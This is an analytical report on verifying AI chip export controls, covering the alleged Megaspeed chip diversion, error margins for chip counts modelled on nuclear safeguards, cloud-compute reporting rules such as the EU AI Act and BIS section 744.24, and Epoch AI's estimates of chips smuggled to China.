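Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that on 12 November 2026 the company announced a "comprehensive census" of its chips, led by an American law firm it had hired. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* adds that Megaspeed didn't disclose how many chips it owns. A census would improve the count of chips found if it listed serial numbers and let officials check a sample of their own choosing. Megaspeed would still need to document any chips it had sold or exported.

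The company's internal records could help with that. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Reuters has reviewed some of them, covering about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. This is nearly three times the value of the imports, but it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the hardware is missing, because the total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. About $300 million of it is cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The purchase orders and delivery notes behind these deals would be much more useful than the total for comparing imports with installed chips.

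Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, through "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* describes Megaspeed employees who didn't want Nvidia's representatives to examine their systems.

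This testimony makes Nvidia's earlier assurance harder to accept. The ban dates from June 2025, so Nvidia had already met resistance at a Megaspeed site when it declared five months later that everything was in place. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in finding no chips missing. None of this shows that its count was false, but it is a strong reason to seek a count from someone else.

US authorities have not announced charges against Megaspeed. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that their investigation began in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. A week later, Commerce added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, a Singapore unit of Alibaba and four other companies to its Entity List. The official reason, quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed,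 firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, was a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The department didn't say that any of the 50,000 chips had reached China. Alibaba denies that it ever diverted restricted chips.

Malaysia is checking with its customs department whether Speedmatrix exported any of the chips it imported. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because a smuggler wouldn't normally declare the export. In Singapore, Megaspeed says an investigation into alleged diversion ended in 2026 without action against it. But Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that the country was still looking at whether Megaspeed had broken its laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed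 investigation*.

### How nuclear inspectors judge a gap

Nuclear inspectors draw up the same kind of balance for uranium and plutonium, and call the gap "material unaccounted for". In a plant that processes these materials as liquids or powders, the gap is almost never zero, because some material sticks to the inside of the equipment and measurements are slightly inaccurate. For example, staff estimate how much material is in a tank by measuring the volume of its contents and analyzing a chemical sample, and both steps introduce small errors. The gap can even be negative, when the plant seems to contain more material than it should. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the measurement error they would expect from honest accounting.

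To calculate that error, they estimate the typical error of each measurement and combine them. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the whole balance is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the typical errors of the individual measurements. An honest plant would show a gap larger than 2σ about one time in 44, and larger than 3σ about one time in 740. Inspectors choose a limit in roughly this range and investigate anything above it. A lower limit catches smaller losses but causes more false alarms.

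A gap below the limit doesn't prove that nothing is missing. A large plant that recovers plutonium from used nuclear fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency expects a typical error of about 1% at such plants, or 80 kilograms, and treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. A loss of ten bombs' worth could therefore be no larger than the typical error. The agency also uses seals and cameras, partly because the balance can't detect small losses.

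A gap above the limit doesn't prove theft either. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel factory at Tokai, in Japan. The gap had an innocent explanation, but the operator needed about two years to recover most of the material.

### An error margin for chips

Counting chips should produce very little measurement error. Most of the gap between an honest company's imported and installed chips comes from delivery delays, while failures and bad records contribute less. Delays always widen the gap, so an official should first estimate how large it would be for an honest company and then add a margin for uncertainty.

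The invented company above received 60,000 chips in a year, or about 1,150 a week. Suppose its past deliveries took an average of six weeks to get from customs to a working rack, and inspectors count only chips in working racks. About 6,900 chips would then be on their way at any time. If the six-week average could easily be wrong by a week, the 6,900 estimate has a typical error of about 1,150 chips.

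Failures matter much less. The company had about 47,000 chips on average during the year, and around 210 of them would have broken at a failure rate of 0.45%. It recorded 150 retirements, so perhaps 60 broken chips left without a record. The typical errors given below for failures and miscounts are assumptions.

| Source of the gap | Expected gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery delay | 6,900 | 1,150 |
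| Unrecorded failures | 60 | 100 |
| Miscounts and mistyped records | 0 | 200 |
| Combined | 6,960 | 1,170 |

The combined error is √(1,150² + 100² + 200²), or about 1,170. With a limit of two typical errors above the expected gap, the company may be short by

6,960 + 2 × 1,170 = 9,300 chips

before officials investigate. Its actual gap of 8,650 is within the limit, although a gap of 15,000 would not be.

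This limit is generous, since a company with quick deliveries could divert several thousand chips without exceeding it. Officials can reduce it greatly by also counting the chips in warehouses, because the delay then affects only chips on a truck that day. The typical error falls to about 220 chips and the limit to about 500, so the same company would have to show inspectors more than 8,000 chips in storage. Inspectors would need to open and test a sample of the boxes, given the substitutes in the Supermicro case.

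Repeating the balance also helps distinguish delay from diversion. Chips in transit in December should be running by March, while diverted chips will still be missing. A growing company always has new chips on the way, so an official should measure the gap in weeks of imports. If the gap rises from six weeks to twelve, either installation has slowed sharply or chips are disappearing.

By this standard, Megaspeed's gap is hard to explain by ordinary delay. Even excluding the November shipment, the gap is 32,500 chips, or about nine months of imports at the company's average pace since early 2023. Imports probably grew over time, so the true delay would be shorter, and the dates in the customs records would show by how much. Chip failures explain little of the gap, because only about 610 of 136,000 chips would fail each year at the 0.45% rate. Even ten times as many failures would explain only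 about an eighth of the original gap.

More than a year has passed since Nvidia's count, so all of those chips should now be in a working rack or an identifiable warehouse. A new count could be much more conclusive than the old one. Until then, the 50,000 figure remains an allegation, although Epoch AI includes it, with wide uncertainty, in its estimate of chips smuggled to China.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

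Chips come in whole units and can carry serial numbers, so they are more like fuel assemblies in a reactor than plutonium in a tank. Inspectors count fuel assemblies one by one and allow no margin for missing ones. If customs, the server maker and the data centre all listed serial numbers, an official could identify which 8,650 chips were missing and ask the owner about each batch. The error margin is useful mainly because those lists are incomplete or held by different companies.

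In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese loan documents listed a serial number for a GB300 NVL72 rack at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries Bloomberg's report. Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought it. It later said the rack was a licensed sample that it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it reached Shanghai is unconfirmed. The rack has 72 chips, and there is no published evidence that it was one of Megaspeed's imports.

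Chips also have far more owners than plutonium does. Governments know and license the few organisations that hold plutonium, so an inspector can usually check both sides of a transfer. Any company can own an H100, and a lawful sale may go to a buyer that keeps no stock list and doesn't know that anyone is comparing imports with installed chips. One missing record can then leave a gap that nobody can close, even if the chips are still in the country.

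The greatest difference between chips and nuclear material is that chips have no comparable inspection regime. Most countries have agreed by treaty to keep accounts of their nuclear material and let international inspectors in. Nvidia visits its customers as a supplier, and when Megaspeed's staff resisted, it could do little except stop selling to the company. BIS officials and Singaporean law enforcement checked Megaspeed together in June 2025. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that BIS staff later had to send their questions for Nvidia through a senior official or get his approval, and that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work in late 2025. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia promised further visits to Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 and has declined to say whether it made them.

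## Reporting who uses rented computing power

Even a perfect count of Megaspeed's chips would not show who was using them. A cloud provider can keep every chip in the declared building, pass every inspection, and rent them all to a company that couldn't legally buy them. Officials need rental records to find out who uses the chips, and these records measure several things that are easy to confuse.

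### Four measures of use

Installed capacity is the number of chips in a building, or their combined computing power. Reserved capacity is the part a provider has set aside for a customer by contract. Chip-hours billed are the number of chips multiplied by the hours a customer pays for, so renting 100 chips for a day comes to 2,400 chip-hours. Operations performed are the calculations the chips carry out, and laws on AI training usually use this measure.

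Suppose a provider has 50,000 H100s in one building. An AI developer reserves 35,000 of them for 90 days, or 75.6 million chip-hours. The provider doesn't charge for time lost when chips break or arrive late, so it bills only 70.2 million chip-hours. In those 90 days, the developer's chips perform 10²⁶ operations. An analyst who knew only the installed capacity and assumed every chip ran at full speed for 90 days would estimate 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly four times the actual number.

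Each company on the route sees a different part of this.

| | Installed capacity | Reserved capacity | Chip-hours billed | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Power use and racks, seldom chip models | No | No | No |
| Cloud provider | Yes | Yes, by account | Yes, by account | An estimate |
| Reseller | No | Its own contracts | What it bought and sold | Seldom |
| AI developer | No | What it reserved | What it paid every provider for | Yes, from its own logs |

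The building owner is often a property company that rents floor space and electricity to the cloud provider, so it may know little more than how much electricity is used. The cloud provider knows the most about the hardware, but some of its customers may be resellers rather than the final users. Only the developer can add up the computing used in a training run that is spread across several providers. If a high total brings legal duties, the developer also has the most to gain from understating it.

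### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

This example uses 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold the US government chose in 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the H100's total processing performance (TPP) as 15,832. Dividing that by the bit length, 16, gives about 989.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training.

No chip keeps up that speed for a whole run, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. The chip-hours needed are

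N ÷ (p × u × 3,600)

where N is the number of operations, p is the peak speed per second, u is the utilisation and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. With 10²⁶ operations and 40% utilisation, that is about 70 million chip-hours. There are 2,160 hours in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,500 H100s for that long.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 million | 65,000 |
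| 30% | 94 million | 43,300 |
| 40% | 70 million | 32,500 |
| 50% | 56 million | 26,000 |

A provider that knows the exact number of chip-hours can therefore still misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two or more. Even developers' own figures can be hard to reconcile. Meta reported that the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.84 million H100-hours. These figures imply an average utilisation of about 35%, but Meta's engineers measured 38% to 43% during the main part of training. The difference may arise because the hours include restarts and later stages of the work. An estimate based on the reported hours and 43% utilisation would overstate the operations by about a quarter.

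A provider's estimate of total operations also depends on the number format it assumes. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training of its V3 model in 2024. At the same 40% utilisation, a developer who used 8-bit numbers throughout would need only 35 million chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations. A provider that assumed 16-bit numbers would report half the true total.

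### The same run at three providers

Now suppose the developer divides the run among three cloud providers. It can train at all three sites at once if the connections between them are fast enough, or it can move the partly trained model from one provider to the next. Provider A does 50% of the work, B 30% and C 20%. The table gives their shares, assuming all three work for the full 90 days. The last column shows what each provider would estimate if it knew only that utilisation was between 20% and 50%.

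| Provider | Customer on record | H100s | Chip-hours billed | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | 16,250 | 35.1 million | 2.5 to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| B | The developer's foreign subsidiary | 9,750 | 21.1 million | 1.5 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| C | A reseller | 6,500 | 14.0 million | 1.0 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 32,500 | 70.2 million | 5.0 to 12.5 × 10²⁵ |

If each provider had to report customers who reached 10²⁶ operations, none would report anything, even on the highest estimate. With a lower threshold, all three providers would report, but they would name three different customers, and an official would have to discover that the customers were working on one model. Even then, the estimated total would range from 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations.

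The chip-hours have no such range, because each provider has to count them to bill its customers. They also set a firm upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done on rented chips. At 100% utilisation, 10²⁶ 16-bit operations take about 28 million H100-hours, so a customer who bought fewer than that from all providers together cannot have done a run that large with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the threshold is 14 million H100-hours.

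### Cloud providers as reporting points

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their largest AI customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They argued that renting gives a government finer control than chip sales do, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a chip maker can't take back a chip it has sold. They wanted the threshold for checks to be high enough to spare ordinary customers, and expected the government to change it as the technology developed.

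In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and seven colleagues took the idea further. They proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers report, and act against customers who break the rules. They claimed that a provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done, and tell large-scale training from other work, using mostly information it already has and without reading the customer's code or data.

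Privacy is a serious objection to these proposals. A list of who rents how much computing power would reveal companies' research plans to officials and to anyone who stole it. A high reporting threshold would shorten the list but still include the customers whose plans are most valuable. Foreign customers might also move to providers in countries that don't collect the information, and the government would then lose both the record and the ability to cut off access.

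Cost is a weaker objection to reporting on the biggest customers. A provider that rents out 10,000 chips has already negotiated a contract and checked that the customer can pay, so checking who owns the customer adds little work. The burden would fall mainly on small providers, and on everyone if the rules were vague. American banks, which face penalties for reporting too little, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up on one by one.

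The greatest weakness of requiring cloud providers to report their customers is that many of the largest users own their chips. Google, Meta and xAI train models in data centres they run themselves, so no outside provider can report them. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscale group, which includes several such companies. A duty on cloud providers covers only rented computing power, so it has to be combined with some form of self-reporting by owners.

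### What a provider can infer about the work

Training a model and running it for users produce different patterns of activity. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with constant traffic between them and a copy of the model saved at intervals. A service that answers users' questions runs on smaller groups of chips, constantly exchanges data with the outside world, and is busier by day than by night. The provider can observe much of this from its network equipment and power meters, even when the customer controls all the software on the machines.

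Some experimental evidence suggests that monitoring logs can reveal what a computing job is doing. Researchers at MIT released logs from the university's Supercloud computing cluster, and in 2022 they challenged others to identify what kind of neural network a job was training from its processor and memory use. Fairly simple statistical methods identified most of the jobs. However, nobody on that cluster was trying to hide anything, and the jobs were tiny compared with a run of 10²⁶ operations.

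Later work gives reasons for caution about using power demand to detect training. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described how large training runs make a data centre's power demand swing sharply, because thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results. These swings would be an excellent sign of training, but they can harm the power grid, so the engineers discussed ways to smooth them, including batteries and extra work for the chips during the pauses. Even operators with nothing to hide will therefore remove much of the signal.

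Some training now also looks like serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the run consists of generating text. A provider that sees only the pattern of activity could easily misclassify such a run.

The method also poses more of a risk to privacy than Heim and colleagues suggested, because records that contain none of a customer's data can still reveal what the customer is doing. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published an attack called Whisper Leak, which used only the size and timing of encrypted data packets to detect whether someone was asking a chatbot about a chosen topic. It worked well on most of the 28 models they tested.

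Inferring workloads from usage patterns is therefore most useful for deciding which customers to question. If a customer says it runs a chatbot for shoppers, but its 8,000 chips have exchanged data with one another day and night for two months and hardly any with the outside world, the provider has good reason to ask for an explanation. The provider can't tell from such patterns whether a customer performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations or 0.9 × 10²⁶.

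### What became of the American reporting order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI put the main reporting duty on developers. A company had to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity, which partly answered the objection about companies that use their own chips.

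The order set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second but didn't specify the number format. Reaching it would take about 101,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers or 50,500 using 8-bit numbers. BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but the requirement never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

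The plan for identity checks began with an order that Trump signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, still described these know-your-customer requirements as a draft a year later, and the department does not appear to have finalized them since.

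The reseller clause addressed a real gap, since provider C in the example above knows only the reseller. The proposal would have made C responsible for the quality of the reseller's checks. But no one would have learned the total for the training run, because each provider would have reported only its own transactions. The proposal also covered only foreign customers, so an American developer could have divided its work among providers without appearing in any of their reports.

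### Developer reporting in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts the reporting duty on the company that develops a model and offers it in the European market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Cloud providers have no matching duty to report their customers' training runs.

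This avoids the problem of divided runs, because the developer has to add up all the computing that went into the model, wherever it took place. It also avoids guesses about utilisation, since the developer can read its own logs or calculate the operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. The Commission's guidelines accept any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

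The approach's weakness is that the number comes from the party it affects. Officials could check it against cloud bills. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations for a model, and its providers billed it for 70 million H100-hours that year. If the model had used all of that time, utilisation would have been under 4%, which is implausibly low. The developer could answer that it used most of the time for other work, which is often true. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments, and much less for the final training runs of the models it released. The bills would give an official a reason to ask for the logs, but wouldn't prove the declaration false.

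The Act also applies only to models that are put on the market. A company that trains a model for its own use outside Europe may not have to report anything to the Commission, even though its cloud provider has a complete record of the chips it used.

### Section 744.24

The US government returned to the subject with Section 744.24 of the export regulations, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns customers from particular countries, whatever they are computing. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia.

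Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives "covered companies" access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The same rule adds country licences and monthly shipment reports.

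According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or four of Nvidia's GB300 racks to exceed the threshold. One customer could have bought more than twice that amount each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the new rule formally abolishes. In earlier guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about one megawatt before cooling.

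The threshold is very low compared with what training a leading model requires. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a leading model with the chips they rent, though they could adapt existing models or run them for many users.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on computing capacity rather than the amount of work done. Read literally, it covers 1,000 H100s rented for one weekend (48,000 chip-hours) but not 700 H100s rented for five years (about 31 million chip-hours), even though the second rental provides more than 600 times as much computing.

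### Links, intermediaries and owners

A provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, including through digital links. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping capacity for covered companies separate.

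A customer that rents from unrelated providers is harder to detect. The 32,500 H100s in the training example could come from 43 data centres, each renting out 757 or fewer. If the customer trained one model across all of them, the data centres would share a workload and might count as linked. No operator could tell from its own records that the workload was shared, and an exporter would be even less likely to find out.

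The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that a licence may be needed when the data centre's customer is not itself a covered company but trains models for one or provides models to one. Suppose a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. Only its contract with the client would reveal the problem, and the data centre would not ordinarily see that contract.

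The following invented data centre in Malaysia shows how much can depend on one intermediary. It has 5,000 H100s and three customers of interest.

| Customer | H100s rented | H100s that count |
|---|---|---|
| AI company with headquarters in Beijing | 500 | 500 |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen video company | 200 | 200 |
| Malaysian reseller, with one client in Shanghai | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,700 | 800 |

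The customers that the data centre can identify itself use 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, which is under the threshold. The reseller's client in Shanghai uses another 100, which brings the total to 12.7 million TPP, over the threshold. A supplier needs a licence to sell this data centre more chips because of a customer whose name only the reseller knows.

Under the rule, a supplier that wants to show it had no such knowledge must obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The results must show whether any customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in the listed countries. Holland & Knight point out that this seems to extend beyond ownership to control. National Law Review reports that BIS included control to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. The check is wider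 than the licence requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a data centre will have to collect information about many customers who turn out to fall outside that requirement.

If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Suppliers therefore have much less reason than before to avoid asking, but they still can't verify the answer. If a data centre sends a false customer list, the supplier's file will still be complete, and BIS will struggle to find the error unless it compares the list with bills, payments or network logs.

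### Changes after delivery

A data centre's customers change after the chips are installed, so a check at the time of sale soon goes out of date. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, with no exception for data centres run by American companies. If the Malaysian data centre had no covered customers when it bought its chips but signed up the Beijing company two years later, it would have to keep count from then on.

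The supplier doesn't have to monitor the site indefinitely. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the supplier must tell the recipient that a later change of use will need a licence and that the party making the change has to get it. After that, BIS depends on the operator to report itself. National Law Review (2026), in a separate alert, advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures can detect such changes after delivery, but few suppliers can see their customers' rental contracts.

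The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has never left the country. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Malaysia could therefore look for one in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, although sanctions and other export rules might still stop it. American providers have no general duty to tell the government about such a customer, because the identity checks of 2024 are still unfinished.

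### Recommender systems

Data centres don't need a licence for computing power that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video or suggest a product. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting content, and WilmerHale adds that a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

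In the Malaysian example, the video company might use its 200 chips only to recommend videos. The count would then fall from 800 to 600 chips, or 9.5 million TPP, and the data centre would be back under the threshold.

The exemption depends entirely on what the customer runs. A customer can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. Training the language model would end the exemption, but the rental contract and the bill would look the same. A provider might notice the change in network traffic or power use, but training a large recommender system also keeps many chips busy and exchanging data. Inference from activity is weakest in cases like this, because the permitted work can look much like the prohibited work.

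### The dispute over authority

BIS had for years taken the opposite view of rented computing. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), cites a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user.

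BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the export control law to remote access through cloud services. The bill has some support from both parties but hasn't passed. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law, and concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government about whether to issue it.

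BIS's best answer is that the licence still applies to hardware. The United States has long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with them, and the rule applies this practice to chips that will serve a covered company. The rule describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays TechCrunch.

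That argument is fairly strong for new shipments. It is weaker for chips already in place, because BIS has to call an operator's contract with a new customer a transfer even though the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. The courts may not settle the question soon, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency rules. A challenger would have to rely on narrower grounds.

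A 2023 control requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a listed country. BIS now also maintains that this has always included exports to a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. The 2023 control has no minimum size, so it would cover a site with 600 H100s that rents 400 to one Chinese company, even though the site is well below 12 million TPP.

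Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued less than six months before the rule, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It didn't mention renting, and it told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop ongoing use of their chips. An operator could reasonably have taken that as permission to continue.

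BIS asks companies to disclose voluntarily if they broke the older rule as BIS now interprets it. These disclosures may provide useful information about past conduct, but honest reporting also becomes riskier, because an operator that applies for a licence under section 744.24 must describe its Chinese customers and may thereby admit to years of conduct that BIS now regards as illegal. Some operators will prefer to drop those customers and report nothing.

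### Whether companies can comply

Under the rule, data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or face restrictions on future exports. WilmerHale complain that BIS hasn't defined "significant" for this purpose, though it presumably means the 12-million threshold. They also complain that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

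The deadline is for getting the licence, not applying for it, and BIS will decide each case individually. A data centre with a few large customers could gather the facts in a week or two. One that rents through resellers, like the Malaysian example, first has to persuade them to reveal their clients, and these resellers have the same commercial reasons to refuse as hardware resellers do.

Companies can ask for changes to the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS will then have 29 days before the deadline to define the rule's terms using their comments.

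## Estimating the chips that reports miss

Smugglers try to keep their chips out of every record described so far, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. Epoch AI, a research group, published one of the most detailed estimates in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

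The study estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or reporters say went missing outside China, and its resale estimate starts with the people who sell smuggled chips inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Both are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the analyst chose, calculates a total, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

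### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts known to have failed. The figures are rounded, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

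Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on the list. One defendant in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty since the study came out, but nobody has been charged over Megaspeed's unexplained chips. The evidence can be firmer in smaller cases. For Hao Global, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal. That figure is better supported than the estimate of about 2,200 based on the dollar value of the shipments.

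The model then discounts the allegations by assuming that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went to China, as did anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, based on a median accuracy of 80%, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that has come to light. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

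A simplified calculation, which is not Epoch AI's model, shows how much depends on the detection rate:

total = alleged amount × share that is accurate ÷ share detected

If 80% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents really reached China, the known part is 225,600.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Undetected part |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 | 56,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 677,000 |
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 2,030,000 |

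The middle figure assumes a rate of 25%. If the true rate is 80%, the figure is too high by 620,000, but if the true rate is 10%, it is too low by more than twice as much, over 1.3 million.

The simplified total at 25% is also well above Epoch AI's median of 530,000, mainly because it counts the two largest cases in full. Counting only three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips lowers the alleged amount to about 191,000 and the total to about 610,000.

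Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the list. At 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each alleged chip adds 3.2 chips to the total, so Megaspeed accounts for 355,000 of the 902,000 chips. If Nvidia was right when it later said it had found the missing chips in storage, and none of them went to China, the total drops to about 547,000.

### The detection rate

Epoch AI gives two versions of its most important assumption, the detection rate. The main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives a median of 24.5% and a range of 10% to 60%. It isn't clear which range Epoch AI used in its model. In the simplified calculation, lowering the top of the range from 80% to 60% raises the lowest total from 282,000 to 376,000 and leaves the highest unchanged.

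The median draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which the study gives detection rates of 25% and 33%, respectively. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, partly because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. The Supermicro charges fit that pattern because they cover purchases over two years.

The comparison is still loose. A tax authority can demand accounts from everyone it taxes, whereas BIS has had only 11 export control officers checking end users abroad, according to a congresswoman quoted in *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. The share of schemes detected may also differ from the share of chips detected. If investigators find one scheme in four but tend to find the biggest ones, they find much more than a quarter of the chips.

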